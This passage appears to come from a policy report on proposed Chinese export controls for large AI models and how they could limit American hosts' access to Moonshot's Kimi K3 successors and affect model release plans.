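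Such a delay could reduce the benefit American companies get from using American hosts. If Moonshot offered its next model only through its own API, an American customer would have to send its data to Moonshot, use an older model or choose a different developer. American officials would like customers to choose a different developer, and have spent two years warning against sending data to Moonshot. The change could help reduce misuse, because Moonshot can monitor its own API.

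The rules could also change how developers design and release models. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final and to keep later ones just below 2 trillion parameters. Staying below 2 trillion will be difficult for Alibaba, which plans models with 5 to 10 trillion.

The controls were still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But since 16 October, exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the scope of this requirement is still unsettled. ChinaTalk thinks it may cover open releases, because the registration form asks about exports made without a contract.

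Neither the draft nor any American order removes Kimi K3 from the computers that already have it. If the controls take effect as written, they will mainly determine whether and when American hosts can get its larger successors.
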